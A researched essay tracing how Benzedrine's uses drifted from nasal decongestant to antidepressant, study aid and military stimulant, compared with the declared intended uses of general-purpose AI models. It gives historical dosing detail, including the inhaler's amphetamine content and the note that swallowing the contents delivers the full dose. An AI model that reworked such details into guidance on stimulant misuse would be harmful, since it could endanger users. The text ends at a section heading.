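# How Benzedrine outgrew its label, and whether a declared intended use can limit a general-purpose AI model

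## What it means to declare a use for a drug or an AI model

Smith, Kline & French (SKF), a Philadelphia drug company, sold the synthetic stimulant amphetamine under the trade name Benzedrine. SKF brought it to American pharmacies in the early 1930s as an inhaler for blocked noses. By the end of the decade, doctors were prescribing amphetamine tablets for mild depression and for narcolepsy, a disorder of sudden daytime sleep, and students were taking the drug to study through the night. Indication drift is a useful name for this kind of change, in which a product's actual and accepted uses move away from the one its maker first sold it for.

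Companies that build AI models now publish statements of what the models are for and what customers must not do with them. Such a statement, like a drug's label, is a declared intended use, meaning what a maker says its product is for in labels, documentation, terms and marketing. We can ask how much these declarations limit the use of either product, and for Benzedrine we have some ninety years of records.

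### One substance, several effects

Amphetamine imitates the effects of the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and tighten blood vessels when the body is under stress. It does this indirectly. According to *A potential role for trace amines in the treatment of septic shock*, amphetamine makes the nerve endings release their stores of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that acts on receptors in the vessel walls and makes them contract. The lining of a blocked nose is swollen with blood, so narrowing its vessels leaves more room for air. Poison Control's *Propylhexedrine (Benzedrex) Some Things Old are New Again* reports that Benzedrex, a later inhaler with a related drug in place of amphetamine, relieves congestion in the same way.

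The brain uses some of the same chemical messengers. Dodd, Ospina-Pinillos and Markowitz (2025), in *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, explain that stimulants alter the brain's levels of dopamine and noradrenaline and, to a lesser degree, serotonin. This typically increases alertness and energy, improves mood, reduces appetite and speeds up the pulse. So the same molecule relieves congestion in the nose and stimulates the brain in much the same way.

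Chemists can change the balance between amphetamine's effects on the brain and its effects on the heart and circulation by changing the mix of its two mirror-image forms. Both forms have both effects, but according to *EVEKEO® (amphetamine sulfate tablets, USP)* (2023), the US label for a modern brand, the left-handed form acts more strongly on the heart and circulation than the right-handed form and much more weakly on the brain. Benzedrine contained equal amounts of the two.

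Gordon Alles, the Los Angeles chemist who turned amphetamine into a medicine, experienced both its decongestant and mood effects from a single injection. Distillations' *Fast Times* (2012) recounts that on June 3, 1929, a doctor injected him with 50 milligrams, five times the dose that doctors later recommended. Seven minutes later his nose was dry and clear. At seventeen minutes he noted palpitations and a "feeling of well being". He was talkative at a dinner party afterward and slept badly. Alles had been looking for a rival to ephedrine, a successful asthma and cold remedy. But when he gave an asthma patient 20 milligrams by mouth, she felt euphoric and was still wheezing two hours later. These are notes on two people with no comparison group, so they show that the two effects can occur together or separately, but very little about how often.

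SKF sold the drug as an inhaler and as tablets. The inhaler held amphetamine base, the free form of the drug, which evaporates at room temperature. A user put the small aluminium tube to a nostril and breathed in the vapour. According to Dodd and colleagues, each tube contained 0.325 grams of the base, with oil of lavender and menthol. Smith, Kline & French's *Benzedrine Inhaler advertisement* (1938) called the inhaler "a volatile vasoconstrictor" and recommended it to doctors for the onset of a head cold. The tablets, which followed a few years after the inhaler, held amphetamine sulfate, a salt of the same drug. The salt is a crystalline powder that dissolves easily in water and does not readily evaporate, so a patient could swallow a measured dose, most of which reached the bloodstream.

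The doses also differed enormously. By the time of Smith, Kline & French's *Benzedrine Inhaler advertisement* (1946), each inhaler held 250 milligrams of amphetamine, compared with 5 to 10 milligrams in the tablets that doctors were prescribing, according to McGill University. One inhaler therefore held the equivalent of more than 25 to 50 tablets, because the tablets contained amphetamine sulfate, and about a quarter of its weight is sulfate. A user who sniffed as directed got a little vapour at a time, but someone who opened the tube and swallowed the contents took the full amount. SKF's declared use depended on people sniffing the drug, which the tube made easy but did not enforce.

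### What an indication is

The medical word for a drug's declared use is indication, meaning a condition that a maker or an authority says the drug treats. The *EVEKEO® (amphetamine sulfate tablets, USP)* label lists three indications: narcolepsy, attention deficit disorder with hyperactivity, and obesity, the last only for a few weeks at a time and only in patients for whom other treatments have failed. It does not list nasal congestion or depression. Yet Dodd and colleagues describe Evekeo, on sale since 2014, as essentially the Benzedrine of the late 1930s, and they report that amphetamine products once had well over 30 indications, including motion sickness, opiate addiction and persistent hiccups. An indication is a poor guide to everything a drug can do, because it reflects the evidence, the law and the commercial plans of a particular date.

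### Who could limit a drug's uses in the 1930s

Federal officials could do little, because the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered what a company printed on the package but not its advertising elsewhere, according to a passage printed just before Arthur Cramp's *The Work of the Bureau of Investigation* when reformers were proposing a replacement for the Act. The Act also didn't require any tests, and Distillations notes that SKF could legally sell its new product without trying it out first.

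The stronger check came from a private body, the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of American doctors, which set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. Simmons (1905), the editor of the association's journal, announced it in *Letter from Chicago*. He wrote that it was technically an advisory committee on the journal's advertising pages, but it would judge preparations whether or not anyone had offered them for advertisement and list the approved ones in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. The same standard would apply to products mentioned in the journal's articles. Fishbein, who succeeded Simmons as editor, described the aim as limiting advertisements to products "of known composition and established merit". The work soon required a laboratory to check makers' claims about composition. Government chemists ran analyses for the Council until it had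 one, according to FDLI Update (2005), a magazine on food and drug law.

Companies took part by choice and could sell a drug without the Council's acceptance. But they needed it to reach doctors through the cooperating medical journals, which gave them a reason to pay for studies. SKF obtained acceptance for its Benzedrine Sulfate tablets in December 1937. An accepted product could carry the letters "N.N.R.", after the title of the Council's book. SKF printed them in its 1946 advertisement for the inhaler, which it was recommending for children with stuffy noses. It also printed them in *emotional equilibrium for the geriatric patient*, an advertisement for a tablet that combined amphetamine with a sedative to improve the mood of elderly patients. There the letters follow the name of the ingredient, Benzedrine Sulfate, but a hurried doctor could easily have taken them as approval of the combination.

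The Council's strictness is hard to judge from its own editors' descriptions. Distillations reports that the University of Pennsylvania study SKF used to show safety dealt mainly with blood pressure, and that long-term questions such as addiction went unanswered. The AMA also had money at stake. Drug advertising paid for a growing share of its operating expenses after 1924, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. The Council could keep an advertisement out of a journal, but it had no power over what a doctor prescribed or how a buyer used the tube at home.

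Congress later gave federal officials more power over drugs. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 wrote into law the division between prescription and over-the-counter drugs. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required makers to prove that a drug worked for the uses they claimed. Even then, amphetamine was loosely controlled. *Beyond America's War on Drugs* dates strict regulation of many such prescription drugs to a 1965 law.

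The term "off-label" fits the 1930s badly. It means using an approved drug for a condition, dose or patient group that its approved labelling does not cover, so it presupposes that somebody has approved the labelling. In 1935 no federal agency reviewed a drug's uses, and the Council's decision on the tablets was still two years away. Distillations applies the term to students who took the tablets in the late 1930s, which is natural shorthand but implies that they had crossed an official boundary. The FDA record *Benzedrine (Amphetamine Sulfate) Tablets* gives an approval date of February 26, 1976, but it covers a single application and does not show whether there were earlier ones. For 1935 the better question is whether a use fell outside those SKF was advertising, which the company chose itself and could change.

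Even where the modern term "off-label" does apply, American law mainly restricts which uses a drug's maker may promote. Doctors may still lawfully prescribe the drug for other uses.

### Where an AI developer declares a use

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The most familiar kind is the large language model. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions. The resulting model consists of one large set of numbers, called parameters. Depending on what the user types, the same model can draft a letter to a landlord, debug a program or explain a blood test, without anyone building a new version for each task.

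Like amphetamine, a language model has many effects, and users do much of the choosing among them. The parallel is weaker on the number of effects, because researchers could look for amphetamine's actions on the body one by one, whereas nobody can list a language model's possible tasks in advance. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) attributes the breadth of the risks to this flexibility. The risks it lists for the most capable models include economic disruption, cyberattacks, biological weapons and political disinformation.

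Developers state what such a model is for in four places: its documentation, a usage policy, a contract or licence, and marketing.

Documentation is often a "model card" or "system card", in which the developer describes the model, reports test results and may name the uses it intended and those it advises against. The main readers are engineers, researchers and officials. Of the four places, documentation is the most like a drug label. But a drug company today needs the regulator's agreement to add an indication, while an AI developer can generally rewrite a model card without outside approval.

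A usage policy is a developer's written rules on what users and business customers may do with its model. No company can list everything a general-purpose product is good for, so a typical policy mostly lists what the developer forbids, such as writing malicious software or stalking someone, and leaves the rest open. This is an unusual way to declare a use. Evekeo's maker, by contrast, names the three purposes it intends the drug for.

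A contract or licence gives the rules legal force. People who use a model on its developer's servers accept terms of service, which usually include the usage policy, and the developer can close an account if it catches a breach. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's servers. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer has no account to close and usually cannot see what people do with their copies.

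Marketing includes launch announcements, demonstrations, advertisements and sales calls. Companies have an incentive to promote a model for many uses, as SKF had with Benzedrine, and a company can easily advertise its model as helpful with almost anything while warning in its terms against relying on the answers. Somebody then has to decide which statement counts. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation with one legal term, "intended purpose".

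Some researchers would add a government register to the four. McKernon and colleagues point out that registries in other industries may ask for a product's intended use, and that the US registry of products containing nuclear material includes limitations on use. For AI, they propose a national database in which developers would describe a model's functions before release, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The word "functions" is apt because it is easier to describe what a general-purpose model does than what it is for. The proposal involves no licensing, so an entry would give officials information but would not forbid anything.

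### Three questions about a declared use

People who argue over whether a declared use "works" can mean quite different things. They may be asking whether it predicts what people will do with the product, whether it stops them from doing anything else with it, or whether it settles who is responsible for any harm. The answers can differ. A "no swimming" sign beside a popular lake is a bad guide to what people do there and may deter only a few of them, but it could still decide a lawsuit after a drowning.

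Evidence on how well a declared use predicts actual use comes from counting what people do. For amphetamine, the sources are sales figures, prescription records and surveys; for AI models, they are surveys and samples of conversations from developers' servers. All of these sources have gaps. Inhaler sales figures do not show whether buyers were treating a cold or using the drug recreationally. Server records leave out every copy of an open-weight model that runs elsewhere, and people do not always tell surveyors the truth about forbidden uses.

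It is harder to show that a declaration prevented forbidden use, because researchers must compare what people did with what they would have done had the maker said nothing. Forbidden use may be rare because few people ever wanted it. Researchers get better evidence when a product or rule changes and they can compare behaviour before and after. Deliberate attempts to make a model break its developer's policy also help, though they test the model's safeguards more than people's respect for the policy.

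The effect of a written statement of use should be separated from the effect of anything else the maker did. SKF's 1946 advertisement advised that an adult should "retain possession of the tube" when a child used the inhaler. This was only advice, whereas a tube that nobody could open would have been a physical barrier. Besides writing a policy, AI developers can train a model to refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. If forbidden use then falls, the policy may have contributed little beyond defining what the engineers should block.

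The evidence on responsibility is legal and consists of statutes, contracts, regulators' decisions and court judgments. Part of the work is finding someone to hold to account. McKernon and colleagues give company registration as the basic example, since it identifies a party whom others can sue. Dividing the blame is harder. On the *EVEKEO® (amphetamine sulfate tablets, USP)* label, the maker warns that snorting or injecting the drug raises the risk of overdose and death, so it plainly expects some people to do so. It also assigns duties to doctors, who are to assess each patient's risk of addiction before prescribing, and to patients, who are to store the tablets safely, preferably under lock, and give them to nobody else. Courts decide whether a doctor's or patient's neglect of those duties relieves the maker of liability, and the label alone cannot settle it.

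## What company and historical records show about Benzedrine's changing uses

Popular histories usually credit doctors with finding uses for Benzedrine beyond nasal congestion. In a typical account, Brecher (1972) writes in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs* that the drug went on sale in 1932, that its stimulant effect led physicians to try it against narcolepsy in 1935, and that other uses soon followed. In the 1930s, Time described Benzedrine as ordinarily a nasal spray or inhalant, noted that larger doses caused sleeplessness, and attributed doctors' changing opinions of drugs to trial and error. If this account is right, SKF played little part while doctors found new uses for its decongestant. But if SKF steered the change, the company was changing its own declared use and doctors were following.

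Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, has checked much of this story against documents. In *Introduction to On speed*, which opens his book on amphetamine, Rasmussen (2009) writes that reliable evidence of what happens inside companies is rare. Where he learned more than earlier historians, it was largely because intellectual property lawsuits had forced secretive drug companies to document their past in public. In one such suit, SKF sued Clark & Clark, a New Jersey firm that had started making cheaper amphetamine tablets in 1941. The trial judge's opinion, *Smith, Kline & French Laboratories v. Clark & Clark* (Forman, 1945), describes at length how Alles found the drug and how SKF sold it. Much of that account comes from Alles and SKF, who had an interest in winning the case.

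### A failed asthma drug

From 1924 Alles worked as a chemist for two Los Angeles doctors who treated hay fever and asthma. Ephedrine, which comes from the Chinese plant ma huang, was new to American medicine and available only in small amounts, so he looked for a synthetic substitute. His first candidate wore off too quickly and did not work well by mouth. Amphetamine did better in experiments at the University of California in 1928. It raised the blood pressure of dogs and rabbits for a long time and worked when the animals swallowed it.

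Alles had a bad night after being injected with 50 milligrams of the new drug in June 1929. A few days later, according to Forman, he took the same dose by mouth and again did not sleep. He had taken ephedrine several times, and he realised that the new drug was many times stronger at keeping him awake.

Accounts of the asthma trials differ. Distillations reports that the woman who was still wheezing after 20 milligrams got relief from a 50-milligram injection a week later, but it left her with nausea and a headache. Alles gave the court a more favorable account, in which a man who had suffered from asthma for three years took 50 milligrams by mouth and breathed easily all afternoon and night, and a woman also improved. Alles had a reason to stress the relief, since his patent rested on the drug's similarity to ephedrine. Even so, the man did not sleep at all, and the woman needed a sedative.

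Alles next looked for a dose that would let people sleep. He gave four people, himself included, 5 or 10 milligrams each morning, and they slept at night. But doses that small gave asthma patients too little relief, and doses large enough to treat asthma kept them up all night. That ruined amphetamine as an asthma remedy, though the small dose still worked well as a daytime stimulant.

Alles applied for a patent on amphetamine's salts in 1930 and received it on September 27, 1932. He did not claim to have invented the base, which the chemist Lazar Edeleanu had described in 1887 without suggesting any use for it. The patent named no disease. Alles wrote only that the salts were useful in treatment and had effects "similar to the effect of the salts of ephedrine". This declared use was very broad, because it included whatever doctors did with ephedrine or might do with it later.

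In court, Clark & Clark tried to use that wording to argue that doctors and patients, not the manufacturer, decided what to use the tablets for. The firm added that they wanted the tablets for conditions such as obesity, where ephedrine was no practical help, so the patent did not apply. Forman rejected this because the firm knew that people bought the compound for its known effects. The appeal court also found that Clark & Clark had infringed the patent, but for a different reason. Biggs (1946), in *Smith, Kline & French Laboratories v. Clark & Clark*, held that an inventor cannot claim a compound's effects at all, since it "works its effects by virtue of its nature" and not because of anything the inventor says about it. Both rulings concern who could sell amphetamine, not who was responsible for harm, but Biggs's reasoning also applies to labels, since a label does not change a compound's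 effects either.

### SKF looks for a market

SKF was already selling the Benzedrine Inhaler when Alles approached the company. Distillations dates the inhaler's launch to 1931, Brecher and Smithsonian magazine's *A Speedy History of America's Addiction to Amphetamine* to 1932, and other histories to 1933. All of these dates precede December 1934, when SKF bought Alles's rights.

SKF could make the inhaler without Alles because it held the rights to the base form of amphetamine. Tablets required a salt of the drug, and Alles held the patent on the salts. In exchange for the patent, SKF gave him royalties, a salary and laboratory space, and it also got first refusal on anything else he invented.

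SKF now owned a drug without an obvious use. Distillations, which draws on Rasmussen's book, reconstructs how the company looked for one. Colds were the natural choice because SKF already sold to people with colds, but Eli Lilly had a successful ephedrine business, and amphetamine worked no better than ephedrine and perhaps worse. Amphetamine kept people with narcolepsy awake and seemed to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease, but neither group of patients was large enough to be very profitable. That left the lift in mood Alles had noticed in himself, for which the possible market was enormous.

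By marketing Benzedrine for mood, SKF was selling an effect that specialists had considered a defect. Ephedrine also stimulates the brain, and according to Forman, researchers before Alles wanted to reduce or eliminate this effect. Alles found that the two drugs affected the heart and blood vessels about equally, but that amphetamine stimulated the brain considerably more. SKF therefore had much more to offer doctors who wanted a stimulant than those who wanted a better ephedrine.

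Distillations dates the tablets' debut to early 1937, but the court record puts the first sales in December 1935 and the start of SKF's promotion in September 1936. The court record is the better guide to when sales began because it rests on the company's own evidence. By its dates, SKF sold the tablets for two years, and promoted them for more than one, before the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry accepted them. In the meantime, SKF reached doctors through letters, free samples, reprints of articles and displays at medical conventions rather than through the journals.

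In early 1937 SKF wrote to 90,000 doctors, almost the entire membership of the AMA. It told them the "main field" for the tablets "will be" improving mood. Given the future tense, SKF seems to have been announcing a use it hoped doctors would adopt, rather than reporting one they had already settled on.

### The Council's limit and SKF's definition

In December 1937 the Council allowed SKF to advertise the tablets for narcolepsy, Parkinson's disease and mild depression. The limit to mild depression mattered because several studies had by then found, according to Distillations, that amphetamine did little for severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia, and often made the last two worse.

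SKF then told doctors what mild depression was. Its early advertisements in the AMA's journal listed apathy and undue pessimism, difficulty in thinking or in starting ordinary tasks, and feelings of weakness and exhaustion. They also listed hypochondria, which SKF described as preoccupation with vague complaints, such as palpitations or stomach trouble, that might have no physical cause. Rasmussen, whom Distillations quotes, estimates that a third or more of visits to family doctors involve complaints like these. Doctors didn't have to accept SKF's definition, and many of those patients surely went home without amphetamine. Still, by stretching the meaning of the approved words, SKF had found a way to enlarge its market without asking the Council for a new indication.

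Historians of psychiatry have often overlooked this episode. Rasmussen (2006), in *Making the first anti-depressant*, notes that critics of the drug industry usually date its hold over psychiatric medicine to the tranquilizers of the 1950s or the antidepressants of about 1960. SKF was selling pills for depression about twenty years earlier. Smith (2009), in *On Speed*, a review for British psychiatrists of Rasmussen's book, agrees with him that amphetamine was the first mass-marketed antidepressant and says that textbooks need correcting.

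Sales of the tablets rose quickly once the journal advertisements began, from $95,000 in 1937 to $175,000 in 1938 and $300,000 in 1939, according to Distillations. By the time of the trial, SKF had sold about 150 million of its 10-milligram tablets for $2.8 million. Sales in those three years totaled only $570,000, so most of the money must have come in later.

The advertisements may not explain the whole increase, because SKF was also mailing literature and samples throughout, and a new drug that patients enjoy taking may spread without much help. At the average price over the whole period, a little under two cents a tablet, the $95,000 in 1937 sales would have bought about five million tablets. SKF made nearly all of those sales before the Council reached its decision, so many doctors evidently did not wait for it.

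The inhaler also kept selling, and SKF claimed to have shipped more than 10 million by the end of 1938. The company had begun selling Benzedrine for mood while still selling it for nasal congestion. Indication drift often happens this way, and it is easy to miss because the original use continues.

SKF told the court that it had sent its literature to about 100,000 doctors every year since September 1936. It said it had also given away more than two million samples and spent $276,750 on research since 1935. That research spending was roughly a tenth of what it earned from the 10-milligram tablets. These are SKF's own figures, and it had a motive to make them large, because heavy promotion helped to prove part of its case, that doctors knew the tablet by sight as an SKF product.

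### Doctors on SKF's payroll

SKF funded prominent physicians. The best known was Abraham Myerson, a Tufts University psychiatrist who published a 1936 paper on the tablets' effects on mood and fatigue. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, note that SKF funded him and credit him with getting doctors to adopt Benzedrine as an antidepressant. Healy (2009), in *Amphetamine's Missing History*, another review of Rasmussen's book, writes that SKF promoted Myerson's ideas about anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. The company also recruited experts to persuade family doctors that many of their patients had emotional problems behind their physical complaints, and that amphetamine would help.

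Myerson later testified for SKF against Clark & Clark. Forman paid some attention to the witnesses' financial interests, pointing out that one doctor on the other side could buy his tablets more cheaply from the defendants. But he placed Myerson among the witnesses who inspired confidence, and he did not mention SKF's funding when weighing them.

Soma Weiss was a professor of medicine at Harvard and, according to Healy, chaired the AMA's drug council. SKF gave his Boston clinic a five-year grant. In a 1939 review article, Weiss called Benzedrine one of the most promising drugs ever developed but did not mention the money, so readers would have taken the article for disinterested judgment. However, Healy does not say when the grant began or whether Weiss took part in the Council's December 1937 decision, so the episode does not show that SKF bought the Council's acceptance.

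Funding also doesn't prove that a finding was false. SKF's influence came more from its ability to choose which doctors to support and whose articles to reprint. A doctor who received only the reprints would have had a one-sided view even if every article was honestly written. Healy reports that by the 1950s SKF appears to have gone further, ghostwriting articles and drawing up research contracts that let it block unwelcome results. It would be unfair to assume, without evidence, that the company was already doing this in 1937.

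### The armed forces

During the Second World War, armed forces took up Benzedrine for their own purposes. Observers had partly credited the German army's early victories to Pervitin, a brand of methamphetamine, and by mid-1940 the British and American forces were looking into stimulants too. Days after the United States entered the war, the physiologist Andrew Ivy of Northwestern University proposed that a federal research office test Benzedrine against other drugs for staying awake. According to Smithsonian magazine, Ivy's first tests found it no better than methamphetamine or caffeine. He came to favour it anyway, although his results showed that it was habit-forming and he had learned little from them about its effects on judgment.

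By 1942 the American military had placed a large order for Benzedrine. Medics handed out hundreds of thousands of packets of 5-milligram tablets, and each airman was allowed two inhalers per combat year. By 1943 every American bomber carried the tablets in its emergency kit.

The military officially issued the pills for fatigue, but Rasmussen told Smithsonian magazine that it was really issuing them "for their mood-altering effects" and that everybody described them as a way to fight tiredness. On his reading, the declared use was partly a respectable name for the other one. He may be right about what commanders valued, but soldiers were also badly short of sleep, and a drug that kept them awake and made them confident would have suited both purposes. It is hard to tell the two apart from records of what medics handed out.

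Rasmussen estimates that up to 16 million Americans had been exposed to Benzedrine pills by the end of the war. That is about the number who served in the American armed forces, so it is best read as an upper limit. Distillations reports that in a 1945 survey of fighter pilots in Europe who often flew long missions, about 15 percent used Benzedrine frequently. In *Benzedrine Sulphate used in War Operations*, Durham finds little evidence that impairment from the drug caused any major wartime disaster.

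One SKF advertisement recommended the tablets "for men in combat, when the going gets tough", and described them as sustaining mental efficiency. The evidence for that was weak. Distillations says that the pills had little or no effect on users' mental ability but often led them to overestimate it.

In 1945 SKF was making a million Benzedrine tablets a day. Rasmussen conservatively estimates that total American production had reached about 750 million pills a year by the end of that year, enough for a million people to take two a day. If both figures are right, other companies were making about half the supply, despite SKF's patent. They competed on price. An obesity doctor told the court that he had paid SKF about $22 per thousand tablets before he switched to Clark & Clark, which charged $3.50. By this point SKF did not fully control who made the drug or what people took it for.

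Forman wrote in the same year that doctors had at first used amphetamine sulfate as a stronger ephedrine but now used it largely for its effects on the brain. The principal uses he listed included treating alcoholic hangovers, barbiturate poisoning, epilepsy and overeating, and caring for "problem children". He counted only two uses that did not depend on the brain, both of which involved relaxing internal organs.

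### Who moved the drug

The records support some of the popular story about doctors, but in its main example, narcolepsy, they acted less independently than Brecher suggests. The idea came from other researchers, who had reported that ephedrine helped narcolepsy slightly. Alles, who had invented the drug and either held or expected a patent, then persuaded a colleague at the University of California Medical School to try amphetamine for it. Forman does not date the study, and nothing in his account suggests that SKF was behind it.

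With mood, the company did most of the pushing. Outside physicians contributed the less welcome finding that the drug failed in severe illness.

In 1936 researchers at the University of Minnesota gave Benzedrine tablets to student volunteers for a psychology experiment, and the students discovered for themselves that the drug would keep them studying. *Distillations* reports that SKF had considered selling it as a study aid. After *Time* and the *New York Times* wrote about student misuse in early 1937, the company hurried to limit the bad publicity and never marketed the drug for that purpose, but students kept taking it.

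Use for weight loss also spread without the Council's approval. Doctors were already prescribing the tablets for it in the 1930s, and half of Clark & Clark's business was in coloured tablets that mixed amphetamine with other drugs such as thyroid. SKF began to pursue this market seriously after the war, when it hired Ivy to study amphetamine's toxicity and he concluded that the drug was safe for dieters. SKF never did much with the psychiatrist Charles Bradley's 1936 finding that amphetamine calmed many troubled children, which became one of the drug's main uses decades later.

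Doctors and users found more uses for Benzedrine than SKF chose to promote. SKF's promotion was probably the main reason one of them, treating mild depression, became a large business, although the company's sales figures do not show why patients took the tablets. The lack of promotion for other uses did little to stop students and dieters from taking the drug.

It is harder to establish why SKF chose to promote Benzedrine for mood than to establish that it did. The documents record whom the company paid, what it mailed and when. These records are consistent with SKF seeking the largest market it could find. But SKF would also have written to the same 90,000 doctors if it sincerely believed it had the first effective drug for mild depression, and its managers could easily have had both motives. To distinguish between these motives, a historian would need something like a memo in which managers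 discussed evidence against the drug and decided to keep promoting it.

The patent lawsuits are unlikely to show what SKF knew about addiction, because the lawyers were arguing about who had invented amphetamine and who had copied whose tablet. Clark & Clark wanted to sell the drug too, so it had no interest in raising the question.

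## What the clinical experiments of the 1930s found

Between December 1935 and the end of 1937, researchers published most of the studies that gave Benzedrine its new uses. The studies were weak by modern standards, and a doctor reading them in 1937 would have had trouble telling which uses would last. Benzedrine became a standard treatment for narcolepsy and for restless or unruly children, but not for mild depression, the use SKF promoted hardest.

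### Narcolepsy

Prinzmetal and Bloomberg's *The use of Benzedrine for the Treatment of Narcolepsy* (1935) appeared in the AMA's journal on December 21, the same month SKF sold its first tablets. They must have started treating patients before then, so they probably got the drug from Alles or SKF rather than a pharmacy.

Narcolepsy suits a simple experiment unusually well. Mațotă, Bordeianu and colleagues describe it in *Exploring the Literature on Narcolepsy* (2023) as a lifelong disorder, so it is unlikely to clear up by itself during a trial. If a man has fallen asleep over dinner for ten years, stops within days of starting a tablet, and relapses when the tablets run out, the tablet is very probably responsible, even without a comparison group. His family can also count the attacks, so the doctor doesn't have to rely on his mood.

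Doctors in 1935 had found that amphetamine helped narcolepsy patients stay awake, but nobody knew what caused the disorder. Researchers have since linked its main form to a lack of hypocretin, a brain chemical that helps keep people awake. Amphetamine works without replacing hypocretin, and it does little for cataplexy, the sudden loss of muscle strength that laughter or anger can trigger in many patients.

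Few people had narcolepsy. Mațotă and colleagues estimate that it affects two to five people in every 10,000. At that rate, between 25,000 and 65,000 of the roughly 127 million people in the United States in 1935 had it, many of them undiagnosed.

*Monoaminergic and Histaminergic Strategies and Treatments in Brain Diseases* traces interest in amphetamine as a diet drug to obese patients who quickly lost weight while taking Benzedrine for narcolepsy. A later study of 162 patients supported using dextroamphetamine, the right-handed form of the drug, as an appetite suppressant.

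### Myerson's theory of mild depression

Abraham Myerson, the Tufts psychiatrist whom SKF funded, published *Effect of Benzedrine sulfate on mood and fatigue* (1936) ten months after the narcolepsy paper. His study covered both normal and neurotic people. Psychiatrists of the time called people neurotic if they suffered from things like worry, fatigue or low spirits but had not lost touch with reality. Most of these people lived at home, and those who saw a doctor usually saw a family doctor.

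Myerson saw minor depression mainly as a loss of pleasure and drive. In his view, patients need not be sad about anything in particular. They no longer enjoy their dinner or their friends, so they stop looking forward to them, and soon nothing seems worth the effort of starting.

This theory let doctors regard Benzedrine as a specific treatment for depression, although they were seeing the same brightness and energy that a general stimulant would produce. Strong coffee perks up most people, but giving it to a depressed patient at best covers up the illness for a few hours. If the illness is itself a lack of pleasure and drive, however, a drug that supplies both seems to correct the underlying fault, much as insulin does in diabetes.

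But Myerson's theory defined the illness by the same things that amphetamine increases in healthy people. In *The Stimulating Action of Benzedrine Sulphate*, Davidoff and Reifenstein (1937) reported giving 10 to 30 milligrams a day to normal people and psychiatric patients. Seven of the normal group became more cheerful, ten became more active and worked more efficiently, and five became more irritable. When the experiment ended, two felt listless and two others asked to go on taking the drug.

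A patient's feeling better on Benzedrine was no evidence for Myerson's theory, since people with nothing to correct felt better too. These results do not refute the theory either, because insulin also lowers blood sugar in healthy people and is still the right treatment for many diabetics. To support his theory, Myerson needed to show that depressed patients gained something from the drug that others did not, such as a recovery that continued after they stopped taking it.

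A book review in Distillations dates SKF's promotion of Myerson's views to the 1940s and 1950s, so the theory may have helped later sales more than the first ones. Still, SKF's earliest advertisements listed apathy and difficulty starting ordinary tasks, which closely fit Myerson's picture of depression.

Other researchers were also shifting their attention from Benzedrine's effects on the nose to its effects on the brain. Nathanson's *The Central Action of Beta-aminopropylbenzene (Benzedrine)* appeared in the AMA's journal on February 13, 1937. Beta-aminopropylbenzene is a chemical name for amphetamine, and "central action" means its effect on the brain and spinal cord. The journal's readers were therefore learning about Benzedrine as a brain drug ten months before the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry let SKF advertise the tablets there.

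### Patients the drug did not help

On May 22, 1937, the same journal printed two studies with more discouraging results. In one, Solomon, Mitchell and Prinzmetal treated three groups of patients, some for up to 16 months. The main group was 28 people with Parkinson's disease following encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic brain infection of the 1910s and 1920s. Another ten had Parkinson's symptoms that their doctors attributed to hardened arteries. The last 22 had a neurosis with asthenia, or weakness and lack of energy. The researchers switched some patients to inert pills for comparison and tried ephedrine in 12.

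Of the 26 post-encephalitic patients who had complained of lacking energy, 25 said they had more, and 22 of the 28 were better able to work. Ephedrine helped as much as Benzedrine in only three of the 12 cases. However, Benzedrine alone did less for these patients than stramonium or scopolamine, two plant-based drugs already in use. Benzedrine helped none of the ten patients with hardened arteries and only two of the 22 neurotic patients.

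The neurotic patients' poor results should have worried anyone planning to sell the tablets for mild depression, because SKF would soon list "weakness and exhaustion" among the symptoms. The test was indirect, since neurosis also covered anxious people, whom a stimulant may well make worse, and the researchers noted agitation and hallucinations among the side effects. But the AMA had published the result in its own journal seven months before its Council accepted mild depression as a use.

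In the other study in that issue, Davidoff and Reifenstein told none of their patients what the drug was, which reduced the effect of expectation. Among 25 patients with dementia praecox, an older name for schizophrenia, 11 became more active but only four became more cheerful. Three catatonic patients, whose illness can leave people almost motionless and silent, improved enough to leave the hospital on parole. The psychosis itself did not change in any of the 25.

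The results in depressed patients were more troubling. Among those with manic-depressive illness, six became more active and six more irritable, but only two had a better mood. One became more depressed and attempted suicide. Severely depressed people sometimes attempt suicide without any drug, so a single case cannot show that Benzedrine was to blame, but it illustrates why a doctor might fear a treatment that restores energy more reliably than it improves mood. Of ten depressed neurotic patients, six became talkative and three felt happier, but the neurosis remained in all ten.

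In a larger study two months later, *The Effect of Benzedrine Sulphate on Certain Abnormal Mental States* (1937), none of 80 patients with major psychoses improved, and 15 temporarily got worse. This confirmed an earlier report by Myerson that the drug failed in the most serious illnesses. Myerson deserves some credit for reporting this while SKF was funding him.

Another psychiatrist gave schizophrenic patients Benzedrine one day and Amytal, a sedative, the next. *Effect of Benzedrine Sulphate Alternated with Sodium Amytal in Schizophrenia* describes the results as "practically negligible". The psychiatrist was not enthusiastic about metrazol, a drug that doctors used to cause convulsions, but its results were considerably better.

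Benzedrine's failures in severe illness hurt SKF less than one might expect, because the remaining psychiatric market was mild depression, where a useless drug is hardest to detect. Many mildly depressed patients recover within months whatever they take. They also live at home, where no nurse or researcher observes them, so doctors rely on what they report.

### How the drug got out of the laboratory in Minnesota

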